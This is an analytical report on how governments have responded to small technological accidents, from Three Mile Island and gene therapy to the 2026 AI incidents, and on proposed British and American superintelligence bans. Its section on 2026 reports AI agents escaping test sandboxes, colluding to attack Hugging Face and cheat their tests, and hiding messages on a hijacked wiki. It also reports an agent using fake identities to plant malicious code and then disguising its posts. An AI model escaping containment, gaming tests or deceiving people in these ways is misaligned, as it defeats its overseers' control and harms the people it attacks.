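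Luccioni and LaCroix think alarm about AI is unusual because much of it comes from the industry itself. A chief executive who warns that his product could end civilisation is also telling investors how powerful it is. They argue that fear of a hypothetical catastrophe distracts people from the harm that particular systems do now. They add that "AI" covers so many different things that the public ends up blaming a single imaginary agent, and that laws written against "AI" in general will fail. The experiments by Longoni and her coauthors give some support to the claim about blame, since participants treated separate AI systems as much the same.

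Defenders of the alarm can reply that comparing outrage with harm already done ignores signal value. The industry's motives do not show that the warnings are false, and many of the people giving them have no product to sell. The campaigners behind the supplement on warning shots want governments to stop the companies' most ambitious work, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing for it. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers believe in the danger, and call the social anxieties behind the panic genuine and justified.

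The complaint about vague laws is harder to dismiss, though it is a weak objection to chip limits like those in the 2025 draft treaty. Cohen's observation that emergency measures outlast the panic is a reason to include an end date or a compulsory review in any law that legislators pass soon after an accident, when they know least about what the accident meant.

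## What small accidents did to nuclear power, gene therapy and pathogen research

Nuclear power, gene therapy and research on dangerous viruses have all had accidents that hurt few or no people, followed by official responses that some experts thought excessive. These cases offer a rough test of the claim that small accidents lead to bans. For each, we need to know what the authorities stopped and what would have happened to the field without the accident. The second question is much harder to answer, and popular accounts often skip it.

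### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the non-nuclear part of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. Instruments in the control room showed it as closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They cut back the emergency water supply because they feared overfilling the system. The core overheated, and part of it melted.

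Very little radiation escaped from Three Mile Island. In its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, estimates that the 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem above the normal background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. It estimates that someone at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly what the area's natural radiation delivers in a year.

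Most researchers who have studied the health of people living near Three Mile Island have found little or no physical harm. *Long-term follow-up of the residents of the Three Mile Island accident area* (Talbott, Youk and colleagues, 2003) covers deaths among 32,135 people up to 1998. Talbott concluded that the radiation did not seem to have caused an overall rise in cancer deaths (ScienceBlog, *20 years laters, no significant cancer increase in Three Mile Island residents*).

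A minority disagree. Steven Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina re-analysed data from an earlier study and concluded that cancer may have increased downwind of the plant, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident Data Revisited* (1997). *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* (2020) cites hundreds of residents who described hair loss, vomiting and reddened skin, symptoms that would require far larger doses than the official estimates. The review *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* notes small increases in lung cancer and leukaemia, and more thyroid cancer than expected, but describes the link between the thyroid cases and the accident as uncertain. The argument continues partly because the instruments meant to measure the release performed poorly in the early stages. The official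 inquiry concluded that the main health effect was mental distress.

Experts contributed to that distress. According to the NRC's own history, its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, began to worry that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might burn or explode. Newspapers printed the warning, and thousands fled. Others had already left after the governor advised pregnant women and young children to go. About 144,000 people left over five days. The NRC then worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion.

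In one survey after the accident, opponents of building more reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, but polls showed that most people did not want to close existing plants or give up nuclear power.

The nearest thing to a ban was a short halt in operating licences. From February 1980, the NRC again let new reactors load fuel and run at low power. It issued the first full-power licence after the halt in August that year, and more than 40 others over the next nine years. In 1985 it allowed the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to restart. The number of operable American reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, and nuclear power's share of the country's electricity grew from 11 to 19 per cent.

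The accident led to a large and lasting body of rules. The NRC tightened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and required plants to report significant events immediately. It also set up an office to study operating data, because it had found that similar malfunctions had happened at other plants and nobody had collected or shared the information. The industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Most of these changes address something that went wrong in the accident, so it is hard to call them an overreaction in principle.

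Some of the rules had effects that the NRC did not intend. One required each utility to have a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles of its reactor, and utilities needed help from state and local governments to do this. New York refused to take part in planning for the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to operate it. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just over the border in New Hampshire, and helped delay it until 1990. In the early 1990s the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, said the agency should look for places where it might be imposing costs that safety did not justify.

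### Did the accident end the building of reactors?

American utilities ordered no reactors after 1978, and between 1979 and 2012 the NRC issued no permits to build new ones. This is why people often cite Three Mile Island as the small accident that killed an industry. The Energy Information Administration's figures show that orders had collapsed several years earlier:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
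|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 (accident in March) | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

Utilities had postponed 70 reactors by September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident there.

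*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), an earlier essay by the same two researchers, explains the reasons in more detail. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year until the oil shock of 1973, and by about 3 per cent a year afterwards. By 1975 utilities had 35 per cent more generating capacity than they needed at peak demand, when they normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which is ruinous for a plant that takes years to build and earns nothing until it opens. A 1978 law began to expose utilities to competition from independent power companies. Reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident like Three Mile Island.

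Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules delayed some reactors already under construction and made them more expensive. But they doubt that utilities would have ordered new reactors in the 1980s even if the accident had not happened.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimate that the United States could have had about 200 more reactors without the accident. Their method, synthetic control, combines the records of other countries to model a United States that had no accident, then compares it with the real one. They point out that 94 reactors were under construction when the accident happened, and that utilities abandoned 42 of them. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident.

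They calculate that cleaner air would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths if nuclear power had replaced coal and gas on the scale they imagine. Even if the response to the accident caused only a tenth of those deaths, it did far more harm than the radiation.

The cancelled construction projects are good evidence that something changed around 1979. The estimate of 200 missing reactors is weaker. It assumes that the United States would otherwise have followed the same path as the other countries, but most of them did not have the same glut of generating capacity or the same change in the law. Building also lags behind ordering by several years, so construction could look healthy in 1979 even though new orders had already dried up. Poberejsky and Gex also report that patents on obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to about 30 in 1980. But they count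 patents on reactors and power plants separately, and neither category fell nearly as steeply.

The accident therefore probably led utilities to cancel some half-built reactors they no longer needed, and may have discouraged new orders later, when worries about coal pollution could have revived the industry. It did not cause the collapse in orders between 1973 and 1978. The NRC also did not need to forbid new plants, because nobody applied to build one for decades.

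### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare liver disorder, ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, which stops the body from clearing ammonia. He had a mild form and controlled it with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors injected him with a weakened cold virus, an adenovirus, that carried a working copy of the faulty gene. His immune system reacted severely to the virus, his organs failed, and he died four days later. He was the first person known to have died from gene therapy.

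The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had broken their own rules. Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the trial's limit shortly before the injection. Earlier patients had suffered liver reactions that should have made the team stop and consult the agency. The consent form left out the deaths of monkeys that had received high doses of a related virus. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with a financial interest in the institute's work.

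In January 2000 the FDA stopped all of the institute's trials on people, and that May the university announced that the institute would run no more of them. The FDA had already halted two cancer trials at the drug company Schering-Plough that delivered a similar virus to patients' livers. The FDA did not stop gene therapy as a whole, but officials asked other researchers for their records. They found that, in trials of similar viruses, researchers had reported only 39 of 691 serious medical problems to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as promptly as it required. The two agencies responded with stricter monitoring and regular safety meetings.

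The field shrank for some years, though researchers still started dozens of trials a year worldwide. It is hard to say how much of the decline Gelsinger's death caused, because gene therapy was already in trouble. In 1995, an expert panel had told the NIH that no trial had clearly shown a benefit to patients and that researchers were overselling their results.

In 2000 French doctors reported that they had given working immune systems to baby boys born without them, the first convincing success for gene therapy. Then some of the boys developed leukaemia, because the virus that delivered the new gene had inserted it next to genes that can cause cancer. Five of the 20 boys in the French trial and a similar British one eventually developed the disease, and one died. In January 2003 the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used the same kind of virus in blood stem cells. This halt was much broader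 than the one it had ordered after Gelsinger's death, which made sense because these trials shared the feature that had caused the cancers.

Gene therapy recovered after researchers changed the viruses they used. Many switched to adeno-associated viruses, which usually provoke a milder immune reaction, and others redesigned the type that had caused leukaemia. European regulators approved a gene therapy in 2012, and the FDA approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. Regulators had stopped Wilson from testing treatments on people, but his laboratory could still do basic research. It found the virus used in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease. A ban on the research itself would also have stopped the laboratory from looking for safer treatments.

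We cannot know whether gene therapy would have arrived sooner if Gelsinger had lived. His death drove away investors and volunteers, which could plausibly have delayed the field, but it also led researchers to move away from a virus that was dangerous at high doses, which could plausibly have helped it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to tell which was larger.

### The laboratory incidents of 2014

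Three mistakes at American government laboratories became public within about a month in 2014. In June, staff at a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory in Atlanta sent colleagues live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, which may have exposed more than 70 staff. On 1 July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox, dating from the 1950s, in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. Ten days later the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a poultry research centre, where the chickens died. Senior managers had learned of the contamination only weeks after staff did. Nobody fell ill in any of the three incidents.

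In response to the anthrax and flu mistakes, the CDC closed the two laboratories responsible and stopped shipments of biological material from its high-security laboratories until it had reviewed their procedures.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. People often call such work gain-of-function research. The White House also asked scientists who already had federal money or private sponsors to stop these experiments voluntarily. An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

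The NIH first wrote to researchers about 18 projects. It eventually identified 21 and exempted ten, including work to develop mice that could catch MERS, which scientists needed to test treatments. That left 11 projects on hold, eight on influenza and three on coronaviruses. During the pause, a government advisory board reviewed the policy, and a consulting firm wrote a risk-benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after a little over three years, when the health department introduced a system in which a panel would review the most dangerous proposals before they received funding. Officials approved two of the halted influenza projects under this system in 2018.

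The pause was less clearly an overreaction than it can look. None of the three mistakes involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they were still relevant evidence. If some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world could lose track of anthrax and smallpox, they could also lose control of a virus that someone had made more contagious. The mistakes were informative because of what they showed about people and procedures, which differ less between laboratories than the microbes do.

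The dispute was also older than the accidents. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each showed how to make H5N1 flu spread between ferrets, and in 2012 researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year. A few days after the CDC's disclosure in July 2014, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group demanded that the most dangerous experiments stop until someone had properly assessed the risks. The incidents gave these critics an opportunity, much as the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a minor AI disaster would help politicians who already want a ban. Without the incidents, there would probably still have been some extra review, but a three-year pause would have been much less likely.

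In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, to last until his officials had written a stricter policy.

### Why plane crashes did not end flying

Civil aviation has much worse accidents, but for a century legislators have responded to them with regulation rather than a ban. A single crash can kill hundreds of people and stay in the newspapers for days, and by the measures psychologists use to predict dread, passengers should want aircraft off the market. Congress made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots, approving aircraft designs and investigating crashes in 1926, when flying was still extremely dangerous.

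Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Regulators do ground aircraft, but usually one model at a time. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, authorities around the world grounded the model. Investigators found that software relying on a single sensor could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing changed the software, and American regulators let the aircraft fly again after 20 months. Because other models kept flying, airlines could accept a long grounding without giving up air travel, which may partly explain why governments were willing to order one.

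### How an inquiry turns one failure into a rule

An accident investigator secures the wreckage and records before anyone can disturb them, works backwards to reconstruct the order of events, and tests the suspected cause, ideally by reproducing the failure. She then asks which other machines could fail in the same way and recommends a change. A regulator can make the change compulsory for every aircraft of that type, so airlines that have never had the problem fix it too.

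The crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, show how important it is to find the true cause of an accident. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline withdrew its Comets from service, and engineers made dozens of modifications to address every cause they could think of, especially fire. Flights resumed in March, although no one had established the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 more people.

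This time the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Engineers at Farnborough put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. Metal fatigue split the cabin at the corner of an opening after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, far sooner than its designers had expected. The Royal Navy had raised much of the Elba wreck, and investigators found signs of fatigue there too. Aircraft makers could now design and test cabins to resist fatigue, and a redesigned Comet began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1958.

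Investigators cannot determine the cause of an accident without evidence. When Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared with 239 people in March 2014, searchers never found the main wreckage or the flight recorders, and the official inquiry could not determine what had happened. Regulators tightened the rules on tracking aircraft over oceans, which should make the next lost aeroplane easier to find, but they could not write a rule to address the unknown cause.

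The investigator also needs to be independent of everyone who might be at fault, including the regulator. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the transport department in 1974, partly so that the board could criticise the government's safety rules. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration decides what to require. Under international rules, the purpose of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. These protections give pilots and manufacturers less reason to hide what they know.

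The other cases lacked some of these conditions. Gene therapy researchers had to report problems to the NIH, but many did not do so promptly, and the people running the Pennsylvania trial had reasons to play problems down. Reactor operators had no good system for learning from one another before 1979. In both fields, officials built such a system after an accident showed they needed it.

A known cause also allows a narrower response. The FDA could leave most gene therapy alone in 2003 because it knew which kind of virus was causing leukaemia. When nobody knows the cause, officials have to choose between stopping too much and letting the danger continue, as the second Comet crash shows. If critics are right that AI developers often cannot trace why their systems misbehave, that is a reason to expect broad halts after AI accidents and to think them more reasonable than they would be in aviation.

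### Which accidents led to a stop

The amount of harm does not explain how long the stops lasted. New reactor orders stopped for decades after an accident with no clearly established deaths, while airlines kept flying after crashes that killed hundreds. After the accidents in nuclear power, gene therapy and pathogen research, officials withheld licences, permission for trials, or money, mostly for a limited time, and no legislature responded by making the research a crime.

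Nuclear power, the only one of these fields that stopped for long, was already losing customers. Each reactor needed a huge investment years before it could earn anything, utilities had other ways to generate electricity, and state governments had gained a way to block finished plants. An accident can do lasting damage to an industry in that position even without a ban.

Temporary stops happened where a government agency controlled a necessary approval or major funding and scientists wanted to resume. The pause on virus research also had a defined scope and exemptions, and officials planned from the start to replace it with a permanent policy. Accidents usually led to repairs where investigators could find the cause, the public depended on the technology, and regulators could withdraw one design without closing the whole industry.

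These patterns are only suggestive because there are so few cases, and the cases have the same selection problem as the case studies of public alarm. Historians write about Three Mile Island because so much happened afterwards, but they seldom study accidents that produced no reaction.

American utilities kept ordering reactors after two early nuclear accidents that are often overlooked. In January 1961, an experimental army reactor in Idaho, SL-1, exploded and killed all three of its operators. In October 1966, part of the core of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted. Utilities ordered 20 reactors that year and 29 in 1967. In gene therapy, four boys died in 2020 and 2021 after receiving high doses of an adeno-associated virus in a trial for a severe muscle disease. The FDA halted that trial, but other gene therapy work continued.

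A fairer test would start from a complete list of accidents, compiled without regard to what followed, and count how many led to a halt. Biosafety comes closest to having such a list. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes and toxins filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases with the CDC, including 11 confirmed infections of laboratory workers. The government did not pause a whole field of research in response to any of them.

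## How governments and companies have responded to AI incidents

In September 2026, two months after AI systems from OpenAI attacked another company, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban some AI research. Until then, governments had mostly responded to AI incidents by suspending a single company or product.

### Two self-driving car crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and so never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not designed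 it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off while the computer was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was watching a television programme on her phone.

Uber stopped its road tests in every city. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state, and in May Uber closed its Arizona operation and dismissed about 300 people. It started testing again in Pittsburgh that December, on a smaller scale. Two years later it agreed to hand its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and to invest $400 million in the combined business.

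Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, but it took no action against Uber's competitors. Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix nine months after her death. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The suspension was a mild response, since Uber's system was poorly designed and its backup driver was unreliable.

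The crash is one of the few AI accidents with opinion polls from before and after. The American Automobile Association found that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78 per cent in early 2017 to 63 per cent late that year. It rose to 73 per cent in the spring of 2018, after the crash, and was still 71 per cent a year later. The crash may have undone much of a recent gain in trust, but fear remained below its early 2017 level.

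The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a minor side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about its technology. Officials complained that the company had not told them about the dragging when they first discussed the crash. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver, but it chose to halt its driverless cars nationwide. It recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed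 about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

California let Waymo keep operating, and by the summer of 2024 anyone in San Francisco could hail one of its driverless taxis. The officials therefore punished Cruise for faulty software and a lack of candour without restricting driverless cars in general. General Motors decided to close Cruise more than a year after the suspension for commercial reasons, though the suspension surely contributed.

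Both crashes were serious for the people involved, and more serious than the accidents that the claim about overreaction is about. Even so, neither state stopped research on self-driving cars.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 came after an incident that caused no physical injuries. On 20 March, a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some payment details of about 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the fault.

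On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It mentioned the leak, but most of its complaints were about how ChatGPT normally worked. The Garante argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its system and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by cutting off access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

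The block suddenly removed a popular AI tool from Italy while neighbouring countries kept it, which gave economists a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 software developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. All of them used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every action, so the researchers could measure how activity changed in Italy after the block and subtract the change in the other two countries. The difference is the effect of the block if activity in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

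Their main measure was whether a developer published a release, a version of a program ready for others to download. On the first two working days, the block lowered the daily chance of a release by 1.2 percentage points among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, roughly half the average of 2.4 per cent. They found no effect over the next three working days, no effect on developers who listed no organisation, and no clear effect on broader measures of activity.

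The 50 per cent fall reflects a change among a small number of people. About 960 of the Italian developers listed an organisation, so the fall means that roughly a dozen fewer of them published something on each of two days.

A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger study that reached a different conclusion. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italians' code. The one exception was that Italians closed fewer "issues", the bugs and tasks that users report. Their daily chance of closing one fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4 per cent.

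Less experienced developers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes, but the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had given these developers faulty code whose errors they could not spot, though they acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

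A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that the productivity of developers in Italy fell by 8.7 per cent in the first week. The three analyses differ even on the direction of the effect, partly because they measure different things. Together they suggest that the block did little lasting damage to Italian programming. Many developers had alternatives, since GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, kept working.

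The evidence that people evaded the block is more consistent. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, so someone in Rome can use one to open a website that is closed to Italians. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On the first working day, actual searches were 52 percentage points above that estimate on Google's relative scale. The gap averaged about 21 points over the week and shrank as the days passed. The researchers also found that the number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent. These entry points are harder for websites to block. The use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

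These figures don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT, because searches show only interest and the researchers had no daily data on actual VPN use. Many employers also forbid VPNs on work computers, so a programmer might have been able to evade the block at home but not in the office.

The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it treated personal data, and the block succeeded in pressuring the company to make changes within a month. It was ineffective at keeping Italians away from ChatGPT, and Kreitmeir and Raschky took the evasion as a sign that such blocks often fail.

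The order may still have been heavier than necessary. The Garante used an emergency procedure, but it could have given OpenAI a deadline to make the same changes while ChatGPT stayed open. Other European regulators investigated without blocking the service. OpenAI had already fixed the leak, which alone would not have justified closing ChatGPT after that, so the case for the order depends on the older complaints.

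The block was also very different from a ban on research. OpenAI kept developing its systems in the United States, and Italians who used a VPN were reaching a product that OpenAI had built and was running. Their success is weak evidence of whether people under a research ban could build such a system themselves.

### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws in software. It was supposed to keep them in sandboxes, environments closed off from outside systems, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

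METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated without payment from OpenAI, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) summarises its findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents had worked out a general method of cheating that would give them the answer to any task in their test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped to steal the answers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later said its models had also got into four other online services.

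The news led Anthropic, another AI company, to review its own security tests. It found that its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the details suggest that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests left the models connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar case, in which a badly configured test let one of its models go online and hack another company.

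The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, also had an incident, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to persuade a real volunteer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people, which the institute said it had never seen an agent do before.

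Another case became public in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks. One account imitated the administrator's name by replacing a Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Techdirt says OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it.

None of these accounts includes a physical injury, and the direct damage appears to have been limited. The incidents vary a good deal in how much we can learn from them about future danger. If a company accidentally connects a model to the internet while testing its hacking ability, we would expect the model to attack real systems whether or not more advanced AI will be controllable. The Anthropic and Meta cases are therefore mainly evidence of careless testing, which still matters because careless companies might also be careless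 with more capable systems.

The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but hundreds of them got around that and cooperated on something nobody had asked for. Cotra, who studies such risks professionally, was surprised by the scale. The fake identities in the British case are likewise informative because the test didn't call for deceiving strangers. Both cases make it less safe to assume that today's containment methods will work on stronger systems, though neither shows that an AI system will one day overpower governments.

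### Pauses, promises and investigations

The companies also paused some training and testing. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after another agent got round limits on internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic paused outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

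OpenAI had already delayed its most ambitious project when Senator Bernie Sanders's office claimed, on 3 September, that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their talk of pausing. The claim was therefore overstated. But only OpenAI could decide how long the delay lasted, and it had ended by then.

The White House also relied on promises. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Its terms, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), are not enforceable in court.

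The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies by the end of September. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack.

Ten US House members from both parties cited the escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which news reports called a "kill switch" bill. His request failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block such a request, so the result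 does not show how many opposed the idea.

British legislators proposed a similar measure. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to amend a cyber security bill so that the government could halt a runaway AI system as a last resort. The government rejected the idea. Such a power would be much narrower than a ban because research would remain legal, but neither country had adopted it.

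### What the two bills would forbid

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives the next day. The British column below follows the version published by ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill.

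| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans permanently | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that surpasses people in most intellectual fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Other work it stops | Automated AI research, and work designed to improve an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons | Training or modifying any system that took at least 10^25 operations to train, until a new federal department has safety rules in place |
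| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | A fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Loss of the right to operate, and forced closure |
| Progress by November 2026 | Second reading due on 13 November, without government support | In committee in both houses |

Both bills would ban some research as well as finished systems. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* explicitly rules out the defences that the work was part of research for other purposes, was meant to bring benefits, or followed a voluntary safety code. A security company might therefore be committing a crime if it trained an AI system to break into networks to help its customers find their weak points.

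To prevent evasion, the British bill would also require the government to keep a register of the main suppliers of computing power for AI. Those suppliers would have to record who used it and how much, and report any suspected offence. The bill "binds the Crown", meaning that it applies to the government's own laboratories, so a secret state programme would be as illegal as a private one. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament why each set of compulsory precautions was needed and why it went no further than the threat required.

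The American pause would affect research sooner. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Fine-tuning is extra training to adjust a finished model. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a covered model to correct a fault. The pause would have no fixed end date, and a president who disliked the department could prolong it by not appointing people.

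The definition of superintelligence in the American proposal seems to have changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some would say that existing systems already do that. Their statement introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds people in most domains. Goertzel and Pitt anticipated this problem in 2012. A small change in the wording could decide whether a company's present work is a crime with a 20-year sentence.

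Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has support from some of the people who would have to stop their work. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thought the present course would most likely end in catastrophe for humanity.

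### Whether the incidents caused the bills

Sanders's office gave the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents as the reason for his bill, but the October 2025 statement had already demanded a prohibition. In March 2026, Sanders had tried to slow AI with a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passed AI safety laws. ControlAI had a draft of the British bill by May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

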